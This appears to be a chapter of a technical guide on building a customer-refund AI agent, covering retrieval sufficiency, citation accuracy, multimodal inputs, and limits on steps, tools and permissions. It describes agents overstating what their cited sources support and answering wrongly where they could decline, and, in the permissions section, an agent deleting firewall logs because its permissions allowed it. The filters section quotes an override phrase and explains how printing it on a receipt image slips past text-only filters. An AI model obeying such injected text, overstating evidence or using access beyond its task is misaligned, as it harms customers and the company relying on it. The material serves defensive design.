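*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so software can apply the definition without knowing the right answer, but an outdated refund page can also count as sufficient.

Ambiguous text is insufficient unless it also includes something that resolves the ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. Similarly, an undated 60-day policy and an undated 30-day policy retrieved together are insufficient, but dates on both would make them sufficient.

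The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label text as sufficient or insufficient, and it matched human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. They then sorted questions from three public datasets this way and compared several models' answers. Even with sufficient text, the models sometimes answered wrongly, generally more often than they declined to answer. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed those errors. With insufficient text, the leading models were still right 35 to 62% of the time, mostly because they had learned the answer in training. Some questions also had only two possible answers, which made guessing easy.

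The models declined to answer less often when they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without it and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34% to 31%. RAG is meant to cause some of this drop, since it gives the models material to answer from, but wrong answers also replaced some of the refusals.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at declining to answer. The agent that Zeng and colleagues tested in 2026 seldom gave an unsupported wrong answer when the evidence was missing, but the two tests differ too much to show how much of this is progress.

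### Sources that do not apply

Law is a good field for studying misapplied sources because a court ruling can be genuine and relevant but no longer valid. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools that use RAG. One of their makers had said retrieval cut false answers "to nearly zero". The team registered 202 questions in advance, ran them between March and May 2024, and scored the answers by hand. A separate scorer agreed with the original label on 85% of a sample of 48.

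The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false, or if it cited a source that did not support it or did not apply to the case. An answer that faithfully repeats an overruled decision fails under this rule, although it could score 1.0 on a check like Google's.

Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on just over 40% and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a smaller library, gave an incomplete answer or no answer 62% of the time and still hallucinated on more than one question in six. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval.

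The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the team could work out likely causes. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. One answer could have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
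| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a standard that the US Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. It cited a real case that was still valid but described the old standard, so a filter for overruled cases would not have caught the error. A company's current help page can mislead an agent in the same way if it mentions last year's refund rule.

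*"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), published on the legal research website LLRX, advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. The study's percentages should not be used to judge the tools on sale now. The causes of the errors are more likely to persist, since a decision's text does not change when a later court overrules it.

### Citation accuracy in agents that search the web

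Agents that search the web and write reports with citations have the same problem on a larger scale, and measurements of their accuracy vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 test on 100 tasks drawn from real use, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

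In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked separately whether a citation's link works, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim. They ran 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

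Their strict method counted a fact as a failure if the judging model could not find it in the retrieved text, even if the fact was true. It also required a citation at the end of a passage to support all the uncited sentences before it, though the agent may not have been using the citation that way. The low scores are therefore better evidence that many citations are hard to verify than that the claims are false.

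More searching made the scores worse. As the team raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Links still worked and pages stayed on topic, so a reader who checked only those would not have noticed. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. If so, a developer who lets an agent search for longer should test the accuracy of its citations again.

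A claim can also overstate what its supporting citation shows. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measures this in reports from seven systems. For each main conclusion, one agent collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning materially overstated. On one set of research questions, 29% of conclusions from OpenAI's Luna 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares may be too high, because a human scorer agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more.

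One likely cause is that the agents rarely read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search snippets for the rest. The team then gave each model the full text of its cited documents and told it to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. Together, the changes cut the share of overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. The reports became 30 to 40% longer, and reading full documents uses far more tokens than reading snippets. In a related experiment, the cited documents took up 117,000 tokens per report for Luna and 324,000 for Sonnet 5.

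Searching does not always improve an answer. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 real user prompts. For the prompts where each model chose to search, they compared its answers with and without search. Search raised factual accuracy by 0.5 to 0.7 points, on a scale up to 5, for three of the models. The score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched on 825 of the prompts, fell slightly with search, from 3.41 to 3.29.

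Since the 2024 studies, the remaining errors seem to have become less blatant. Leading agents that search now mostly cite working, relevant pages. In Singha Roy and colleagues' results, at most 1.2% of conclusions from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models received the worst score, which covers outright fabrication. But no common test runs from 2024 to 2026, so the size of any improvement is unknown. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark follows the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to source reliability. An agent can therefore score well on citation accuracy even when some of its claims faithfully repeat an unreliable page.

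### Remedies and their costs

An agent can decline to answer when the evidence is weak, but this also loses correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that 35 to 62% of the models' answers were right even when the text was insufficient, so declining in every such case would have lost them. They instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence, and had the system decline when the result fell below a chosen threshold. This raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10%. Training models on examples of "I don't know" worked less well, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined. A company could set a high threshold for refunds, where it needs a reason it can check, and a lower one for questions about shoes.

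Asking the customer works when the customer knows the missing fact. If the lookup returns two orders, the agent can ask which one to refund. This adds a step to the conversation, and it is unsafe when the customer could gain from a false answer. For a late parcel, for example, the agent should take the delivery date from the courier's records.

Showing sources lets people catch errors but leaves the checking to them. Magesh and colleagues point out that lawyers who verify every statement and citation lose much of the time that AI legal research tools are supposed to save. Hiding a bad source can be worse than showing it. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The team suspects that the software suppressed citations to cases marked as overruled but kept the statements based on them, so users had no link to the warning that the case had been overruled.

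Dating documents and removing old ones is the most direct remedy for outdated policies. The work is routine, but it continues for as long as the agent is in use and doesn't catch a current page that quotes an old rule. For the refund limit, a company can avoid that risk by storing the number of days in one database field and having the payment function check it before issuing a refund.

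## Images, audio, documents and screens as inputs

The refund agent has so far worked with typed messages and text documents, but customers also send photos, scans and voice messages. The guides encourage developers to build multimodal agents, which handle such inputs as well as text, but give much less help with these inputs than with text.

### What the guides advise

Google Cloud gives two examples. In one, an agent identifies a plant's species from a photo and then looks up how to care for it. In the other, an agent transcribes a support call and judges whether the caller is frustrated, so that it can escalate the ticket. Neither example includes steps or a failure case, although the same chapter explains text retrieval from embeddings to re-ranking. In the plant example, if the agent names the wrong species, it will retrieve accurate care instructions for a different plant.

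OpenAI's guide advises developers to use computer-use models for older systems that have no API. These models work through the same screens and buttons as a person. The guide covers this in one sentence in its section on tools. OpenAI's product documentation is more practical. In it, *Voice agents* compares three designs and lists what to test, though only for OpenAI's own products.

The guides' focus on text matches what most teams had built by 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed developers of agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 93% accepted text and far fewer accepted anything else, but the largest planned growth was in images, video, scientific data and data about places and times. Only 29 people answered this question, and the sample leaned towards the researchers' own contacts. In interviews, teams said they had put off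 multimodal work because correct output was harder to recognise, the infrastructure was more complex and the data cost more. Developers can follow the guides' advice on text fairly directly, but they have to work out most image and audio handling themselves.

### Converting to text or reading directly

The older design turns everything into text first:

1. Optical character recognition (OCR) extracts the text from scans, speech recognition transcribes audio, and a captioning model describes photos.
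2. The agent reads the resulting text as if the customer had typed it.
3. Search, filters and logs work on that text as usual.

The newer design skips the conversion:

1. Software divides an image into small patches, or a recording into short slices, and an encoder turns each piece into an embedding.
2. The language model reads these embeddings together with those for the words of the request.
3. The model replies or calls a tool. It produces no written version of the input unless the developer asks for one.

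Suppose a customer writes on 29 July to ask for a refund on shoes bought in a shop. The customer database has no record of the order, so the customer sends a scanned receipt and a photo of the damage. The company refunds shoes within 30 days of purchase unless the customer caused the damage.

| | Text first | Direct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the receipt | OCR may misread a faint digit. | The model may misread it too, or supply a plausible date. |
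| Layout of the receipt | OCR may attach a price to the wrong item. | The model sees the columns, but small print may blur if the software shrinks the image. |
| Damage to the shoe | The caption may leave out the detail that matters. | The model can look for that detail, but may misjudge it. |
| Record for later checks | The extracted text shows what the agent read. | Only the image and the model's answer remain. |

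Misreading one digit on a receipt can change whether a customer gets a refund. A receipt dated 20 June is 39 days old and too late for a refund, but if the agent reads the date as 29 June, the receipt appears to be exactly 30 days old and the refund goes through. The safest remedy is to take only the transaction number from the receipt and fetch the date from the shop's till records. A misread transaction number will usually return no record or an obviously different purchase. Without till records, the developer can use both OCR and the model's direct reading of the image, and ask the customer whenever the two dates disagree, though both methods may misread faint print.

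The photo is harder to handle. A captioning model that runs before anyone asks a question might write "a black running shoe with a damaged sole", which doesn't tell the agent whether the glue failed or someone cut the sole. The developer can fix this by making the captioning model a tool that the agent calls with a specific question. With either design, the agent can't tell from the photo alone whether the shoe is the one on the receipt or whether the picture is genuine.

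### Searching pages as images

Developers face the same choice with a company's own documents. A size chart or an assembly diagram can lose its meaning when OCR reduces it to lines of text. According to *VL-DocIR* (2026), research on searching such documents has moved from OCR towards embedding an image of each page.

Many of these systems use late interaction, which keeps an embedding for every patch of the page and every word fragment of the question. The search compares them all:

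score(*q*, *p*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*qᵢ* · *pⱼ*)

For each fragment *qᵢ* of the question, the search finds the patch *pⱼ* that matches it best, then adds up the scores of those matches. In a question about heel height in size 42, one word can match a diagram and another a table row. A page with 1,000 patches needs 1,000 embeddings, while ordinary vector search needs one per passage.

Researchers usually score these systems with nDCG, which is higher when relevant pages appear near the top of the search results. Each relevant page adds its relevance divided by log₂(rank + 1), and the total is then divided by the best total possible. If only one page is relevant, the score is 1 when it ranks first, 0.63 when it ranks second and 0.5 when it ranks third. Papers often multiply the result by 100.

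*NanoVDR* (2026) reports that the best models score above 90 on the first version of ViDoRe, the main benchmark. They score 59 to 65 on the second version and 57 to 59 on the third. One reason for the drop is that the people who helped write questions for the second version saw only a description of each document, so they couldn't borrow its wording. Real customers haven't seen the page either, which makes the lower scores a better guide to production. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) reached 63.4 on the third version in February 2026, counting the top ten results instead of the top five. A search that always ranked the only relevant page second would score about the same.

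Small differences between models' benchmark scores mean little. *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) notes that a page's embedding changes slightly depending on which other pages the software processes with it, enough to move a benchmark average by about 0.15 points out of 100.

Text sometimes works better than page images for retrieval. *Document-as-Image Representations Fall Short for Scientific Retrieval* (2026) found that images generally did better on the ViDoRe benchmark, but text did better on scientific papers, which averaged 947 tokens a page. ViDoRe's text came from OCR, so recognition errors may explain part of the lower score for text there. A company could therefore index its written policies as text and its illustrated catalogues as page images. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* recommends using both text and images where the text is easy to obtain.

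All these scores measure whether the search finds the right page. The model still has to read that page correctly, and models have improved quickly at some kinds of reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model reached an accuracy of 0.84 out of 1 in a test on string quartet sheet music, compared with 0.19 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheet music is an unusual document, but its meaning, like a chart's, depends on the exact position of small marks.

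### Voice agents and delay

The text-first design for speech chains together speech recognition, a text agent and speech generation. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* calls this the most common approach. It lets a developer reuse an existing text agent and store a transcript, but the transcript loses the caller's tone. A sarcastic "That's just great" looks like praise in text, so Google's frustration example works better with a model that hears the audio. That model can still misjudge a caller's mood, and the worst result of a wrong guess should be a transfer to a person. Some laws also restrict software that infers emotions.

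Delay matters far more in a phone call than in most agent work. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 15% of respondents called delay a critical obstacle. Five of the 20 teams they interviewed needed real-time responses, and delay was the main problem for the two teams building voice agents.

Suppose the software waits 0.5 seconds to confirm the caller has finished, transcription takes 0.3 seconds, each call to the language model takes 0.8 seconds and speech generation takes 0.3 seconds. A simple reply starts after 1.9 seconds. The refund run in Google's example needs four model calls, so its reply starts after 4.3 seconds even if every tool responds instantly. Replacing the separate transcription, language and speech models with a single audio model would save at most 0.6 seconds, because most of the delay comes from the agent's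 repeated calls to the language model.

OpenAI's *Realtime and audio* describes a setting that shortens the transcription step by delivering partial text sooner. But an agent that acts on partial text may receive "the order from the twenty" instead of "the order from the twentieth" and start looking up the wrong date.

OpenAI's newest voice design, GPT-Live, uses one model to listen and speak at the same time while a second model reasons and calls tools in the background. The caller no longer waits in silence, but may change a request, such as a payment, while the agent is already carrying it out. OpenAI therefore advises developers to test corrections that arrive during background work, and to check that what the agent says it has done matches what it did. It also recommends testing accents, background noise, names and numbers. When measuring delay, developers should time interim replies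 such as "I'm checking" separately from the answer, and compare the 95th percentile as well as the median, since a good median can hide a few very slow calls.

### Operating software through its screen

A computer-use agent runs the reason-act-observe loop with a screen as its tool. The software sends the model a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as clicking a point or typing a word, and the software performs the action and sends a new screenshot. OpenAI's guide suggests this approach for systems without an API, but the company now plans to use it more widely. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, described GPT-6 Astra as a way to avoid building an integration for every application.

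Scores on the older standard test have risen fast. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a real desktop, and people complete about 72% of them, according to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*. The best models scored around 30% on OSWorld in July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) shows that by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best complete agent system 90.2%.

OSWorld 2.0 has harder tasks and reports two scores. The partial score gives credit for each part of a task the agent gets right, and the strict score counts only tasks it finishes completely. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, quoted the benchmark's first results, and Steel.dev has collected later ones:

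| System | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, the best in the first results | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, on tasks that need no internet | 72.6% | not given |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The systems were tested under different conditions, so their scores can't be ranked closely, and most of the scores come from the systems' own makers. The scores are also already a little old. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the company's newest models as better at computer use.

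For payments, the strict score is the relevant one. An agent that finds the customer and enters the right amount but refunds the wrong order has done most of the task, but the money is still lost. In the benchmark's tests, agents struggled most when they had to recover information no longer on the screen, track many items, resolve conflicts or adapt to changed requirements. A single refund is simpler than most of these tasks, but a morning's backlog of refunds in an old accounting program involves several of these difficulties.

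Operating a screen is also slow and expensive. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0 in OpenAI's simulation, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per task. On an easier set of browser tasks, Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% at an average cost of $5.81.

An API is also safer for actions that change something. If a payment request times out and is sent again, a well-designed API can use the request's ID to detect the repeat and prevent a second payment. An old program may treat a second click on "Refund" as a new payment. Operating a program through its screen is therefore easier to justify for looking up records than for paying out money, and a company that processes many refunds would do better to build a small API.

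Newer models cause fewer accidents. In OpenAI's tests on computer tasks, bad outcomes occurred in 2.4% of cases for GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI selected tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates should be lower in ordinary work.

### Storing photos and recordings

Google Cloud recommends its Cloud Storage service as a durable, low-cost place to keep users' documents, images of bug reports and recordings of feedback calls. Other services then index these files, which hold more personal information than the agent needs. The shoe photo may show the inside of the customer's home, the receipt may include a name and part of a card number, and a recording captures anyone else in the room.

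Processing a receipt also creates more copies of its data. The company may then hold the scan, the extracted text, an embedding and a log entry, and deleting the scan leaves the other three. The refund agent needs only the transaction number and date in the long run, so the company could keep those and delete the rest once the dispute period ends.

However, OpenAI advises developers of voice agents to save the audio, tool results and other records from each test so that they can verify the outcome. It also suggests starting with synthetic speech, which avoids storing customers' voices at that stage.

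The model's provider may keep copies as well. One healthcare team told Pan and colleagues that it relied on contracts to stop providers from training on its users' data. OpenAI offers eligible API customers a zero-retention option, but this doesn't affect copies on the customers' own servers.

### Filters that read only text

OpenAI's guide illustrates its safety checks with a customer who types a message telling the agent to ignore all previous instructions and pay out $1,000. Two small language models, a moderation service and a set of fixed rules inspect the message. The rules, which work only on text, are a character limit, a list of banned terms and pattern matching.

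If the customer instead prints the same sentence at the bottom of the receipt and types "Here is my receipt", the fixed rules check only the typed message, which is harmless. A model that reads the scan directly also receives the printed instruction, so the prompt injection bypasses the filter.

The text-first design makes the gap easier to close, because the developer can send the extracted text through the same filters as typed messages. A filter attached only to the chat box will miss the extracted text, so the developer has to add this step. When the model reads the input directly, the developer can run OCR separately for the filter or use a classifier that accepts images. OCR may still miss faint or distorted writing that the main model can read.

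Speech has a similar gap, and timing makes it harder to close. In the chained design, OpenAI suggests checking the transcript before the agent responds and generating speech only after the answer is approved. Each check delays the reply. A model that generates speech directly can start sooner, but a filter that waits for a transcript of its reply may flag a sentence the caller has already heard.

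A computer-use agent takes everything on the screen as input, including emails, adverts and other customers' notes, so a filter that checks only the user's request misses almost all of it.

Output filters can have the same weakness. OpenAI's guide recommends checking an agent's output for personal information. A check that reads only text will catch a card number written in a reply but miss the wrong customer's receipt attached as an image.

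## Limiting steps, tools and permissions

Limits on an agent's steps, tools and permissions reduce the harm an attack can do even when nobody recognises it, and they also reduce the harm from ordinary mistakes. A filter may miss an instruction at the bottom of a receipt to pay out $1,000, but the instruction can do little harm if the agent has no means of making that payment.

### Workflow or agent, one agent or several

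The strictest limit is to set the agent's steps in code rather than let the model choose them. OpenAI advises teams to confirm that a task meets its criteria for an agent before building one, because fixed code may be enough if it does not.

Developers can also combine the two. The development kit described in Google Cloud's *Startup technical guide* includes components that run agents in a fixed order, at the same time, or in a loop with a maximum number of rounds. In the guide's example of a loop, one tool generates a picture of five bananas and another counts them. The loop ends when the count is right or the rounds run out. A model does the creative part, but the loop requires the count and limits the number of attempts.

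A company could split refund requests in a similar way, with code handling every request that fits the 30-day rule and an agent handling only the exceptions, such as late parcels and half-returned orders. The agent would then make fewer mistakes in total, but its error rate would probably rise because it would get only the hard cases.

Where a task does need an agent, OpenAI recommends getting as much as possible out of a single one before adding others, since each extra agent adds complexity. It suggests splitting an agent up when its instructions contain too many if-then branches to maintain, or when it keeps choosing the wrong tool even after developers improve the tools' names and descriptions. Overlap between tools matters more than their number. Some teams manage more than 15 distinct tools with one agent, while others struggle with fewer than 10 similar ones.

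Google Cloud does not share this preference. It calls its kit "multi-agent by design" and recommends several specialised agents, each using the cheapest model that can do its part. This could save money when most requests are routine, but Google Cloud gives no measurements comparing the two designs. A developer can also send easy steps to a cheaper model without creating another agent.

For security, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict boundaries between them, so that an agent that reads customers' messages cannot also pay refunds. Separating them helps only if the paying agent checks what the reading agent passes on. In one of the agencies' scenarios, other agents come to trust everything a procurement agent produces. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in that agent's workflow can then change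 contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

For refunds, ordinary code rather than a model can compare the order with the rules and make the payment. This separates the two functions without adding a second agent that someone could trick.

### How errors add up over a run

If every step of a run succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and the agent never repairs one, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, a run of 10 steps succeeds 82% of the time and a run of 50 steps 36%.

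| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | Longest run that succeeds at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 2 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 5 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 21 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 105 steps |

Small gains in reliability per step allow much longer runs. A model that improves from 98% to 99.5% per step can take about four times as many steps at the same overall reliability.

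Errors are seldom independent, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose the agent never fails on half of its requests and succeeds at 96% of steps on the other half. The average is still 98% per step, but 56% of 50-step runs now succeed, instead of the 36% expected if every step had the same independent 98% chance of success. All the failures are in the hard half, where only 13% of runs succeed. A developer who looks only at the average would not know which customers' requests keep failing.

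Each tool result also lengthens the text that the model reads, which tends to lower its performance as a run goes on. When this happens, a success rate measured on short runs overestimates the rate for long ones.

The assumption that agents never repair errors is too pessimistic. If an agent catches and corrects half of its mistakes, the failure rate per step drops from 2% to 1%, and runs of 50 steps succeed about 60% of the time. But some mistakes are harder to repair than others. A lookup with a mistyped order number returns an error, and the agent can easily try again. An agent that notices it has paid the wrong customer may not be able to get the money back. For the refund agent, a good check just before the payment is therefore more useful than removing one lookup from the run.

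### Setting a maximum number of turns

Google Cloud warns that even advanced models can get stuck in reasoning loops, and that overlapping tool descriptions make this more likely. A limit on the number of turns ends such a run. The refund run in Google's example needs four model calls, so a limit of ten would cap its cost and still leave room for a failed lookup or two.

A developer can set the step limit a little above the longest successful test run. A limit that is too low will cut off runs that are recovering from a mistake, making the agent less reliable. OpenAI also recommends limiting failed attempts and having a person take over when the agent exceeds that limit, for example after it repeatedly fails to understand what a customer wants.

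When a run reaches its limit, the software has to end it properly. If the software stops the refund agent after the payment but before the reply, the customer hears nothing and may ask again. The software should check whether the payment went through and then tell the customer.

Limiting each agent separately doesn't limit a multi-agent system as a whole. The six agencies describe a small design flaw that makes agents repeatedly replan and hand unclear tasks to one another until they strain the system's resources. If every handoff starts a new count, no agent ever reaches its own limit, so the agents need a shared limit.

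### How teams limited their agents in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* shows how common short runs were. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and 6 running pilots. They also collected 306 responses to an online survey, and their main results use the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

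Sixty people answered the question about steps. Of their agents, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened ("fewer than 10" elsewhere in the paper), and 47% ran for fewer than five. Prototypes and research systems tended to run for more steps. Interviewed teams said they set limits because of the difficulty of the problem, unpredictable planning and delay. Some used rules of thumb to set a hard limit on steps or model calls.

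In 16 of the 20 cases covered in the interviews, developers defined the sequence of tasks in advance. One AI agent for insurance always looks up a patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but it decides how to complete each step. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect real systems.

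Fourteen of the 20 teams used models without further training. Teams said training takes a lot of work and that they would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed. Even switching to a newer model could break an agent, because teams had developed its instructions and tests around the old model's behaviour. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

Of the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to review the results. Eleven of the 29 who ranked their challenges put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability and the ability to handle more users.

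The sample limits what these figures can show. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, and social media, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Even if the 60 people who answered the question about steps had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 68% would be about 12 percentage points. The 68% might also include agents whose steps nobody limited, such as a chat agent that asks the customer a question after three steps.

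The study also can't show that short runs made these agents succeed, because it has no comparable group of failed deployments. Pan and colleagues found that most agents in use were simple, but they did not rank the agents by quality, although they state in a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning that "the best agents are deliberately simple".

The interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several generations old. A 10-step limit that suited those models may be too tight for current ones, which are much more advanced. But some reasons for keeping runs short have little to do with the model's ability. For example, a company may want a person to approve a large payment however accurate the agent is.

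### Rating tools by risk

A limit on steps does not stop an agent from doing serious damage in one step, so OpenAI recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk. The rating depends on factors such as whether the tool can write data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating can trigger an automatic response, such as an extra check before a high-risk call or a handover to a person.

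OpenAI gives no formula for combining the factors. A cautious developer could let the worst factor decide, since an irreversible payment is no safer for needing few account permissions. The refund agent's three tools might then have these ratings and limits:

| Tool | Reasons for the rating | Rating | Limits set in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the refund policy | Only reads, and the policy is public | Low | Searches current policies only |
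| Fetch an order | Only reads, but returns personal data | Medium | Returns only the logged-in customer's orders |
| Pay a refund | Moves money and is hard to reverse | High | Pays once per item, up to its price, to the original card, within a daily total |

The order lookup would probably count as low risk under OpenAI's factors, because it changes nothing and moves no money. However, a customer could use it to find out someone else's address, so the rating should also account for how sensitive the data are. Tools that look fairly harmless individually can also be more dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read orders and send emails can send one customer's order details to another.

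Removing a tool is the simplest protection. For companies with thousands of tools, Kartakis and colleagues recommend giving agents short, selected lists. They expect agents with fewer tools to be faster and more accurate. Google Cloud points out that each tool is one more option the model could choose wrongly.

A developer can also narrow what a tool does. In Google Cloud's example, the model supplies the order number and the refund amount. A safer function would take the order number and the returned items, then calculate the amount itself, so the model could not request $1,000 for a $90 pair of shoes. Similarly, one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed wrote simplified functions around its production tools and let the agent call only those.

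### Enforcing permissions outside the prompt

A developer can write "look up only the current customer's orders" in the agent's instructions, but a cleverly worded message may get the model to ignore them. Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, is much stronger when other software enforces it. On a cloud platform, this usually works as follows:

1. An administrator creates a service account, which is an identity for software instead of a person.
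2. The administrator gives the account a role that lists the operations it may perform.
3. The agent's software uses this account for every call.
4. The platform compares each call with the role and rejects anything the role doesn't allow, whatever the model wrote.

Google Cloud's project templates set up such roles automatically. The company writes that the roles keep an agent away from unauthorised resources "even if its own logic is compromised", but this protects only resources outside the role. If the role lets the refund agent read all orders, the platform will accept its request for another customer's order.

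Security engineers call this problem the "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on a company's devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

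The remedy is to check the user's permissions as well as the agent's. For example, the refund agent's lookup can take the customer number from the login session instead of the model, so nothing a customer types in the chat can change whose orders it returns.

Permissions are harder to limit when an agent uses many systems. One team told Pan and colleagues that it gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but that agents could get around these limits when tools and documents had conflicting permissions. Six teams avoided much of the problem by giving their agents read-only access. For example, an agent that investigates outages writes a report and proposes a plan, and an engineer carries out the repair.

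The timing of the check also matters. In another scenario from the six agencies, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up account information. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored earlier. The attacker can then use sensitive account functions and move on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. To prevent this, the agencies recommend a central service that checks permissions afresh for every request, and isolating agents so that an attacker who takes over one can't easily reach the next.

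Singapore's framework takes the same general approach. Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI* lists least-privilege access to tools and data among the framework's technical controls. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia says the design choices recommended for the planning stage include limits on access and a "robust identity and permissions framework". Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists privilege compromise as a common threat identified in the framework. The six agencies use this term for an agent that has gained more access than it needs, whether through an attack or a careless setup.

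### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Permissions are of little use if several agents share an identity. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on it. If the refund agent shared a key with an agent that gives advice on shoes, the shoe agent could pay refunds too, and the payment log would not show which agent had made a payment. If someone stole the key, staff would have to shut down both agents to cancel it.

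A permanent key works for anyone who copies it, so the agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done, and extra rights granted only for the subtask that needs them. The refund agent, for example, could normally have read-only access. After checking an order against the policy, code would issue a credential that allows one refund on that order within two minutes. A thief who found the credential in a log the next day could not use it, and an attacker who already controlled the agent could use it only for that one refund, within the two minutes.

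Kartakis and colleagues advise developers to keep keys in a dedicated service and supply them when the agent runs, instead of writing them into the code. The model never needs to read a key. Software can attach it after the model has chosen a tool, so no message can make the model reveal it.

The six agencies also advise that an agent should not be able to change its own privileges or write to logs. Otherwise, someone who gained control of the agent could remove its limits or delete the evidence.

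Permissions also tend to grow over time. A company may give an agent access for a special project and forget to remove it, or check the agent's rights only when it first goes live, as in the agencies' procurement scenario. The agencies recommend regularly auditing identity and privilege changes and comparing the register with the agents that are running.

### Sandboxes and spending limits

Three of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran their agents in sandboxes or simulations. One agent, which updates old code to work with newer software, makes and tests its changes in a copy of the real system. The changes reach the real code only after they pass automatic checks. Inside Privacy reports that Singapore's framework also suggests developing agents in sandboxes that can connect only to approved servers.

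Sandboxes suit work that someone can check before it takes effect. Developers can connect the refund agent to a test version of the payment system, but a real refund has to happen outside the sandbox. A company therefore also needs to limit how much the agent can spend.

Spending limits can cover computing costs or the money that the agent pays out. For computing costs, the six agencies recommend rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks, which also disrupts attacks that try to exhaust a system's capacity. For payments, a cap on each refund isn't enough, because with a $50 cap and no other limit, 200 requests could cost the company $10,000. The payment system should also cap the total per customer and per day, since it has a record of all payments and the agent may start each run without that record.

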